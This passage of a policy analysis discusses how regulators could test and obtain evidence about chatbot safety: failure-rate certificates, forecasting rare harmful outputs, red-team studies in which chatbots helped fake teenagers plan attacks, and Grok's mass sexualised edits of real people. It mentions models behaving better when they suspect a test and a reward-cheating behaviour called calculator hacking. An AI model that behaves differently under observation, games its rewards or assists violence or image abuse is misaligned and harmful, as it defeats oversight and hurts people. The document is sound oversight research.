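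Even a well-designed test covers only one version of a model, which the developer may replace within months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model often considered that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real conversations.

### A certificate for a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, so that test results can serve as legal evidence. They compare this to setting a speed limit, since society accepts some accidents at any speed it permits. The choice is political, and they want the authority to make it openly before anyone tests the system.

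Engineers then estimate the failure rate with a method called RoMA. They take one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, they record how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, a standard formula gives the probability that a random alteration will cause an error. The engineers repeat this for many photographs and average the results. They then add a margin for sampling error, and the system passes only if the total is no higher than $\delta$.

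The certificate therefore covers random variation within a stated range of inputs. It does not cover deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs or unfairness, and it lapses when the developer materially updates the system or the conditions of use change. Its main legal attraction is that others can check it. A regulator can repeat the test with the same $\delta$ and range of inputs to see whether the system still passes, but cannot test a company's statement that it "takes safety seriously" in this way.

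Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answers on a small network, a 300-neuron system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Their car-braking example is a proof of concept, though, and they say that full validation would require certifying a real deployed system.

RoMA is harder to apply to chatbots because it needs a confidence score for each possible answer, which makes sense for "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" but not for an essay. A tester could reduce the chatbot's answers to "complied" and "refused", but would then depend on a grader to classify them. The scores must also follow a normal distribution, and they often did not when researchers added random typing errors to text. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures, but the formal guarantee no longer held.

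Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the permitted alterations until the scores meet the mathematical assumptions, for instance by swapping words for others with similar meanings. But this changes what the certificate covers. Distressed people make typing errors, and a regulator should not exclude those errors just to simplify the statistics.

The safety margin creates another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of inputs needed for a margin $t$ is

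$$n=\frac{\ln(1/a)}{2t^2},$$

where $a$ is the accepted chance of error. For a margin of 1 in 1,000 and a 5 percent chance of error, $n$ is about 1.5 million, whereas the rule of three needs only 3,000 clean trials to reach the same limit. At the aviation standard of one in a billion, with a 1 percent chance of error, $n$ is about $2.3\times10^{18}$. No company could run that test. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough, but at this level the problem is fatal. A version of the rule of three would still need about 4.6 billion clean trials.

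Another part of the proposal would be easier to adopt. Levy and Perl divide the total risk among different conditions of use:

$$P_{\text{total}}\approx\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{failure in condition } i)\le\delta,$$

where $w_i$ is how often condition $i$ occurs. For a chatbot, one condition could be a conversation with someone in crisis. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is of that kind and 1 in 10,000 of those goes wrong, they contribute 1 in 10 million to the total, or 10 failures a day in 100 million conversations. The regulator could set a separate limit for each condition and test the most dangerous ones hardest, but it would need data from live use to know the weights.

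### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A test with no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use that information. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

They start with the probability that a particular request will produce a forbidden answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Two requests may both draw a refusal when a tester tries them once, although one has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a dangerous answer and the other a 1 in 50 million chance. Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 in $n$ requests reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

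$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-b},$$

where $C$ and $b$ are constants that they estimate from the ten worst requests in the test.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests. The worst 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 9 million, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 3,000. A single run of the test would almost certainly be clean. But $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 16 to 8, and if it halves again with each tenfold increase in $n$, the forecasts are:

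| Requests | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | about 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | about 1 in 7 |

The company could then look for the weakness before the public finds it.

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. Across these settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86 percent when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. That margin is wide, since the true value for a forecast of 1 percent could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. The method also underestimated the risk about a third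 of the time, although a simpler statistical method did so 72 percent of the time.

They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous, because many tiny probabilities add up. A company that fixes only the requests that regularly cause trouble may therefore leave much of the danger in place.

Measuring such small probabilities requires special access to the model. To reduce computation, Jones and colleagues mostly used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one exact dangerous sentence. This method misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they generated complete answers and searched them for a keyword that correct instructions would contain. This is closer to real use, but it would also count a safety warning that contained the keyword. In this experiment, their predictions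 of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that users don't adapt to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to deployments 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of 100 million conversations a day. The models tested are also old now. Such a forecast is better suited to helping a regulator decide when to investigate further than to deciding whether a company has complied. The regulator could require developers to report the elicitation probabilities of the worst requests in their tests, which would be much more informative than reporting only that a model passed.

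### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

The best-known outside test of 2026 was much simpler. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate worked with CNN and published the results on 11 March, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Character.AI.

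The scenarios covered school shootings, bombings of synagogues and attacks on politicians. The supposed boys signalled an interest in violence and asked for practical help. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes one conversation about long-range rifles that the chatbot DeepSeek ended with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

The headline finding was that eight of the ten chatbots helped plan violence. LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* says these eight gave help, such as advice on targets or weapons, in more than half of their responses. That threshold covers a wide range of rates. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* gives a rate of 100 percent for Perplexity and 97 percent for Meta AI, but a chatbot that helped 51 percent of the time would also have counted among the eight. The two chatbots below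 the threshold, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused in only 68 percent and 54 percent of cases, respectively.

The researchers also scored whether a chatbot discouraged the user by recognising his violent intent and warning him about the consequences. Claude did this in 76 percent of responses, according to the centre's own summary, reposted in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. It refused in only 68 percent, so some of its responses must have contained a warning without an outright refusal. Character.AI, by contrast, encouraged violence in seven cases, and in one it suggested that the user "use a gun" on the head of a health insurance company.

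AI Productivity's *Study* reports 720 responses, or 72 for each chatbot if the researchers divided them equally. The margin of error on Claude's and My AI's refusal rates is then about 11 percentage points either way, so chance could explain the gap between them. The real uncertainty is larger because several responses came from each scenario, but chance still can't explain the gap between Claude and Perplexity. If My AI had given just four more helpful answers, the headline could have been nine out of ten.

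Whether an answer counts as help also depends on the conversation around it. ChatGPT gave a would-be school shooter maps of a campus. The same maps would be a good answer for a new student, and anyone can find them online. The answer was a failure because the user had already shown signs of planning an attack. To show that chatbots make attacks easier, testers would also have to measure how much more an attacker learns from a chatbot than from a search engine.

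The companies mainly replied that the results were out of date. In a passage quoted by the gun-rights website Bearing Arms (2026), Ars Technica reported that several of them said they had made changes to improve safety since the tests. They may well have done so, but a regulator would want evidence, which it could get by repeating the original questions and adding new ones on the same subject. If a chatbot improved only on the published questions, the company probably corrected those answers without fixing the underlying weakness.

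When Baroness Kidron cited the study in the House of Lords, the conversations were already at least two and a half months old. She conceded that it concerned attackers in the United States but argued that "the capability is the same and the risk is real", according to Parallel Parliament. That is a fair inference. The study is strong evidence that these safeguards could fail without any elaborate trick, and since March no company on the list has been able to call the danger unforeseeable. One recorded answer might be enough to prove a breach of a strict output rule, while under a process duty the results would justify a demand for the company's own tests and risk assessment. The results do not show how often real teenagers receive such answers, because the researchers chose the scenarios and nobody knows how common similar conversations are.

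In May 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office needed less than half a day to obtain detailed plans for deadly bombings and attacks on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Claude had done best on the fixed questions in the March study, but its safeguards still failed against persistent investigators. The time investigators need is a useful measure of the safeguards. If the same team needed two weeks next year, they would have improved, even though all four chatbots would still have failed. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings in response to the findings.

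### When the test itself is a crime

Researchers can ask a chatbot for an attack plan and store the answer, but in the UK a tester who gets a model to generate an image of child sexual abuse may commit an offence by doing so. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" when they tested for such material. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

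Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for testers they have authorised. It covers investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, and testing whether a technology can be used to produce such material. This testing includes tests of general-purpose models.

The government originally planned a defence only for investigating child abuse image generators. It widened the plan in November 2025 to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made without their consent, and text such as advice on grooming children. Ministers may authorise charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images. Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to foundation figures cited in a UK Government announcement.

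Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The Home Office explained in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that a tester who seriously broke the safety conditions might need to face a criminal penalty, limited to a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defence, but ministers can choose the testers and set technical conditions without a vote. The Home Office's reason is that the technology and the list of suitable testers will both change quickly.

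The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has a defence only once the regulations exist and ministers have authorised that tester. Section 111 does not require any company to test its model. A developer that does not want to know how its image generator behaves can choose not to apply for authorisation, unless another law requires it to find out. When ministers announced the plan, some campaigners thought it did not go far enough, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

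Even authorised testers have a reason to prefer statistical designs that produce fewer illegal images. Measuring a failure rate of 1 percent with 10,000 requests would create about 100 new abuse images. If the regulator only needs to know whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers can plan 3,000 trials and stop at the first failure. A safe model would probably produce no illegal images in such a test, and an unsafe one would produce only one.

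## Records, live-use data and access that regulators could demand

An outside test shows how a chatbot answers testers, but not how it answers real users, what the company knew before launch, or how many bad test runs the company did not disclose. Only the company has that information, but several laws already let regulators demand it.

### Who can demand what

Ofcom's broadest power is the information notice, under section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) says Ofcom can send one to anyone who appears to have relevant information or be able to generate it. That includes companies with no safety duties under the Act, such as the provider of a standalone chatbot. The request must be proportionate and serve one of Ofcom's online safety functions, but those include research and drafting codes of practice. Ofcom could therefore probably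 ask a provider how often its standalone chatbot encourages suicide. In February, Ofcom (2026) was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks of its standalone Grok app, although it could not investigate the app for creating illegal images.

A notice can also require a company to run a test. Ofcom normally sets the terms, and it can supply the test data or tell the company to draw a sample from its own service. The company's staff run the test, preferably on a separate server, and usually send back totals and percentages with no personal data. In serious cases Ofcom can watch by video call, but it cannot operate the system. It can demand this live view only from regulated services and the businesses that support them, such as app stores.

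Section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom require a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company must pay and assist. Ofcom can use this power when it suspects a breach by a regulated service or wants to understand the risk of one. It either appoints the expert or approves the company's choice after checking for conflicts of interest, so the company has less control over the expert than a platform in the EU has over its auditor. Once Ofcom has opened an investigation, it can also interview current and former employees, including those outside the UK.

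The European Commission has similar powers over very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. It can demand data and an explanation of how a company designed and tested its algorithms (Article 40). It can inspect premises, copy records and question staff (Article 69). It can also order access to databases and algorithms, make a company keep documents, and appoint outside experts (Article 72).

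Article 40 also gives researchers access to data. A national regulator can approve, or "vet", researchers who want internal data to study systemic risks or a company's response to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using this route to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers without this approval, including those at nonprofits, can ask only for data that is publicly accessible on the service. For ChatGPT, that might include shared conversations and published custom GPTs, but not private chats.

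The AI Act's powers concern the model. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft under which the Commission could ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and permission to modify the model. Recital 1 of the final rules on EUR-Lex confirms that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request source code.

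| Power | Who can use it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice, including a required test (Online Safety Act, section 100) | Ofcom | Anyone likely to have the information |
| Skilled person's report (section 104) | Ofcom | Regulated services |
| Data, inspections and monitoring (Digital Services Act, Articles 40, 69 and 72) | The Commission; national regulators can also demand data | Very large platforms and search engines |
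| Internal data for research (Article 40(4)) | Vetted researchers, through a national regulator | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Public data for research (Article 40(12)) | Researchers who meet the law's conditions, including those at nonprofits | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Documents and information (AI Act, Article 91) | The Commission | Providers of general-purpose models |
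| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office or its experts | Providers of general-purpose models, on the two grounds above |

These powers are broad, but a regulator still has to know what to ask for. Four kinds of evidence are especially relevant to chatbots, and each can mislead a regulator who relies on it alone.

### Risk assessments and launch decisions

Dated records are the best evidence of what a company knew and when. Suppose a test on 3 March finds that a new model encourages suicide in 2 percent of conversations with users in crisis. A manager approves the launch on 10 March, and on 20 March the company completes an assessment rating the risk as low. The dates are more damaging to the company than anything in the assessment, because UK law requires a regulated service to assess a significant change before making it.

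Such records can also be written to impress a regulator. Staff who disagreed with a launch may have said so only in a meeting, and Ofcom can't demand confidential legal advice. A regulator should therefore ask for earlier drafts as well as the final assessment, and for the test results that managers had when they approved the launch.

A numerical forecast is easier to check than a rating of "low", which is hard to prove wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such a forecast, developed at OpenAI. Researchers take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. An AI grader counts the bad answers. After launch, the same grader measures the new model in real use, so anyone with both sets of figures can see how accurate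 the forecast was.

Across several releases of GPT-5 models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming no change. The worst of them was for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the forecasting software after GPT-5.4's release.

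Errors of that size make the method a poor basis for deciding whether a company has complied, but it would still improve the record of a launch decision. If a company forecast 2 dangerous answers in 100,000 and then found 40, it would have to explain the difference. It could avoid doing so if it had described the risk only as "low".

### Failure rates from real conversations

The best-known published figures on suicide come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For a service with 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people a week.

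These estimates are strong evidence that the danger is foreseeable, and no large provider can now call such conversations too rare to assess. But the estimates describe only what users wrote, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI reported only a relative change in the answers, an estimated 65 percent drop in the share of responses that fell short of its standards. That could mean a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. Among a million answers to users in crisis, the first would leave 35,000 failures and the second 3,500.

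OpenAI also reported that its new model complied with its standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9 percent does not measure how often the model fails in live use either.

Rare events are hard to measure even with full access to the data. Let $\pi$ be the true share of messages that show suicidal thoughts, $s$ the share of those messages that a detector catches, and $f$ the share of other messages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags altogether is

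$$q=s\pi+f(1-\pi),\quad\text{so}\quad \pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the detector flags 0.145 percent of messages, catches 90 percent of the relevant ones ($s$) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest ($f$). The true share is about 0.05 percent, roughly a third of what the detector flagged. If $f$ is actually 0.12 percent, the true share is only about 0.028 percent. Because an error of 0.02 percentage points in $f$ nearly halves the estimate, a regulator should ask for $s$ and $f$ as well as the result.

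Graders disagree about the answers too. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 percent of cases. If two clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, agreement of 74 percent implies that each is wrong about 15 percent of the time. Graders who are wrong that often could not check a limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. A narrower definition would help, because "encourages the user to go ahead" leaves less room for disagreement than "undesirable". A panel could also settle the doubtful cases.

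A regulator also has to specify what it is counting. If each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of encouraging suicide, a conversation with 100 answers has nearly a 10 percent chance of containing at least one that does. A company and a critic could therefore publish very different rates, both correct, if the company counted answers and the critic counted conversations. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones as its methods change. When a company changes its definition, a regulator could require it to grade the same month's sample under both the old and new definitions.

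### Sampling private chats

Chatbot conversations can be more private than the public posts that moderators check. For example, a person who tells a chatbot about wanting to die may have told nobody else. European data protection law gives health information special protection, and users who fear that officials will read their chats may stop asking for help.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want to keep. Software removed names and account details, AI graded the answers, and the researchers published only aggregate figures.

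These protections make the sample less representative. Someone in crisis might well choose a Temporary Chat. If half of all crisis conversations are missing from the sample, and their failure rate is three times that of the sampled ones, the true rate is double the measured one. Removing names also doesn't fully protect users, since someone who mentions being the only vet on a small island is easy to identify.

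Outsiders can avoid the company's private data by using public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations people agreed to share with researchers. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were weaker but still informative. Forecasts about suicide may be weaker still, because people probably confide less when they know researchers will read their messages.

Ofcom's approach to required tests suggests another solution. The regulator could write the instructions, have the company sample and grade its own chats, and receive only the totals. Officials would then read no private conversations, but the company would be assessing itself. An independent expert, bound by a duty of confidentiality, could check a small number of the chats inside the company with names removed. That seems the best compromise because it limits both how many people read the chats and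 how much control the company has over the result.

### Complaints and incident reports

A complaint or incident report can prove that a particular failure happened and that the company knew about it from a certain date, but counts of such reports prove much less. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure, so it might reflect more dangerous users, better detection or a greater willingness to call the police. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be a good place for the missing context.

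If a company receives 100 complaints from 10 million crisis conversations one year and 200 from 40 million the next, the number of complaints has doubled but the rate has halved. Even the rate depends on who complains, and someone who has died cannot report the chatbot. A company that hides its complaint form will also look safer than one that makes complaining easy.

When a child dies in the UK, a coroner can ask Ofcom for help. Ofcom can then require a regulated service to disclose what the child saw, how the service's algorithms delivered it and how the child responded. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created notices that require companies to preserve such data for the coroner. According to Ofcom's *Statement* (2024), the regulator updated its guidance in December 2025 to cover these notices. Neither power applies if the child used a chatbot that is not a regulated service, or if the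 person who died was an adult.

Reports can also reveal faults that a count of bad answers would miss. In October 2026, the group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on another kind of failure. A chatbot could answer a suicidal teenager perfectly even if the system meant to warn the parents failed to do so.

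### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations and railways. A company that submits one has to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion, so a regulator can look for the weakest step.

Suppose a company wants to show that at most 1 in 1,000 of its answers to users in crisis encourages suicide. It argues that the model writes such an answer 1 time in 100 and that a filter misses 1 in 10 of them:

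$$0.01\times0.1=0.001.$$

The multiplication is valid only if 0.1 is the share of the model's own bad answers that the filter misses. If the company tested the filter on crude messages from internet forums, the figure may be far too low, because the model's mistakes are likely to be subtler. If the filter missed half of them, the rate would be 1 in 200. This error could easily go unnoticed in a list of test results, but a good safety case would expose it.

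A bad safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A chatbot company that has already announced a launch date has a similar reason to look only for evidence that its product is safe.

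OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. The paper acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company described safeguards that a safety case could draw on. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When staff use a model, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the company adds protection against misuse.

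The September guidelines deal with training powerful models and investigating their misbehaviour, not with conversations about suicide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the AI Act. A regulator that asked only for OpenAI's existing safety documents might therefore receive little about suicide, and would have to request a safety case on that subject.

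### Answers, documents or the model itself

Anybody with an account can study a chatbot's answers without the company's agreement. But an outsider cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, and the company might recognise the testers' accounts. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research concluding that such "black-box" access is not enough for an audit.

Internal documents can fill some of these gaps. They may show that a company knew of a weakness, or that it ran a test ten times and published the best result. But they are still the company's own account, so a regulator needs data or tests to check them against.

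With access to the model, experts can measure the probability of answers too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They can also switch off the filters to see how much the product depends on them, or retrain the model slightly to see how easily dangerous behaviour returns. Such testing requires scarce expertise and creates a security risk, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards.

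A regulator checking whether a product encourages suicide would probably learn more from internal documents and samples of live use than from the model's weights, because what a user reads depends on the whole product, including its filters, hidden instructions and memory of earlier chats. Access to the model matters more for a danger like help with a biological weapon, where a regulator can't wait for failures in live use and needs to know what the model can do.

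### A request about encouragement of suicide

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month to users in crisis, and the law allows at most 1 in 1,000 of them to encourage suicide. No regulator has set such a limit, but enforcing one would require evidence of how many answers encouraged suicide. Under an ordinary process duty, the same evidence would help a regulator judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

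The regulator could begin by asking for these documents:

- every assessment of suicide risk since the launch before last, with earlier drafts;
- each launch decision, with the forecast failure rate and the results of every test run, including abandoned ones;
- the definition of encouraging suicide that graders use, and any changes to it;
- complaints and incident reports about suicide, with the number of crisis conversations in the same period;
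- a safety case for the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The regulator would write 4,750 different conversations, many of them long, and keep them secret until the test began. The company's staff would run each one once through the complete public product while officials watched. The chatbot would pass if no more than one answer encouraged suicide, which gives the same 95 percent confidence as the earlier example with 4,750 trials.

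The company would also draw 10,000 answers at random from the previous month's million. At the legal limit, about 10 of them would encourage suicide, and the regulator could set the thresholds in advance:

| Dangerous answers in the live sample of 10,000 | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The rate is below the limit, with about 97 percent confidence |
| 5 to 15 | The result is inconclusive, and the company must draw a larger sample |
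| 16 or more | The rate is above the limit, with 95 percent confidence |

To protect privacy, an AI grader would read all 10,000 answers and clinicians would read only those it marked as dangerous. Having clinicians check 500 of the others would not prove the grader reliable, since finding no dangerous answers would still be consistent with a rate of 0.6 percent, six times the limit. Hiding 200 known dangerous answers in the sample would be a better test. If the grader found only 160 of them, or 80 percent, the maximum number of detected dangerous answers allowed for a pass would fall from four to three.

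The sample also leaves out users whose distress the company's detector missed. Suppose a slower, more sensitive check of 200,000 conversations that the detector did not flag finds 20 with users in crisis. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 31, or roughly 6 to 15 missed crises per 100,000 unflagged conversations. Clinicians should read all 20, because a chatbot that has not detected a crisis is more likely to handle it badly.

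The company would need a fresh assessment before replacing its main model, and would have to repeat the test on the new one. It would also need an assessment after a death that followed conversations about suicide, credible evidence that a safeguard had failed, or five or more dangerous answers in a monthly live sample. A chatbot whose true rate of dangerous answers was 1 in 10,000 would reach five by chance only about once in 23 years. Monthly sampling would probably need a new legal duty in the UK, because Ofcom does not expect to use its existing power for open-ended or continuous tests.

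Under this scheme, a rate of dangerous answers above the limit in live use would count as a failure. So would launching a model before assessing it, leaving a known bad result out of the assessment, or giving the regulator misleading figures, even if the live sample contained no dangerous answers. One dangerous answer would not be a failure, but the company would have to show when it learned of the answer and what it changed afterwards.

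## The Grok case as a test of both approaches

The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the closest thing so far to a real test of process duties and output rules on the same generative system. In late 2025 and early 2026, users on X, the social network xAI then owned, used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images.

### Undressing people by reply

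*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists the steps that making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to take. Somebody had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a short instruction to Grok, and Grok's account would post the edited picture in the same thread.

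*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research organisation AI Forensics, reports that such requests grew more common throughout December. A new image-editing feature came out on 29 December, and two days later Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

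### How many images, and of what?

AI Forensics published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. It draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and on a separate set of 20,000 images that Grok generated in the same week. Ninety-five percent of the posts were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post.

Google's Gemini model classed 53 percent of the images as showing someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and most of those people appeared to be women. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* applied this figure to the 50,000 posts, but the figure covers only the images. Gemini also classed 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal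 attire.

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, and for children

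$$\frac{101}{20{,}000}\times 4.62\text{ million}\approx 23{,}300.$$

Since 101 is a small count, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate of 3 million has very little sampling error, but it depends heavily on the definition of "sexualised", which included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the centre also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Musk's bikini picture would therefore presumably have counted.

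Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the *New York Times*. They used two AI models to look for sexualised images of women among 525,000 of Grok's images, checked a selection by hand, and arrived at a minimum of 1.8 million such images over nine days. This is lower than the centre's figure partly because it leaves out images of men and covers a shorter period. Nobody has established how many of the images were illegal, but if 1 in 100 of the 3 million was, that would be 30,000 illegal images in 11 days.

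### What X changed

X restricted Grok twice in January, while governments were beginning to respond.

| January 2026 | X | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 | | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain how it is protecting UK users |
| 8 | | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 | Lets only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's account | |
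| 12 | | Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 | Stops all users from having Grok's account put real people in revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |

The subscription rule reduced the number of images but didn't change what a subscriber could make. AI Forensics found that verified users requested 22 percent of the images before the rule and almost all of them afterwards, and concluded that X had "monetized the restriction". The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images.

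The second restriction seems to have had more effect. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by 13 or 14 January, so X had probably begun to tighten its safeguards before it announced them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Many older images stayed up. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in the centre's sample were still public on 15 January.

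Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone app was still undressing real people in images after 14 January.

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, 50,041 of which contained a generated image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3 percent of the image conversations. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person shown, so they may have consented.

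The later study's 3 percent can't be compared directly with the earlier 65 percent, because it counts only intimate images that a user had explicitly requested, not everyone in a swimsuit. It also doesn't show how often Grok refused. If users made 2,000 such requests, Grok complied with about three-quarters of them, but if they made 15,000, it complied with about a tenth. A regulator would need the number of requests to judge X's safeguards.

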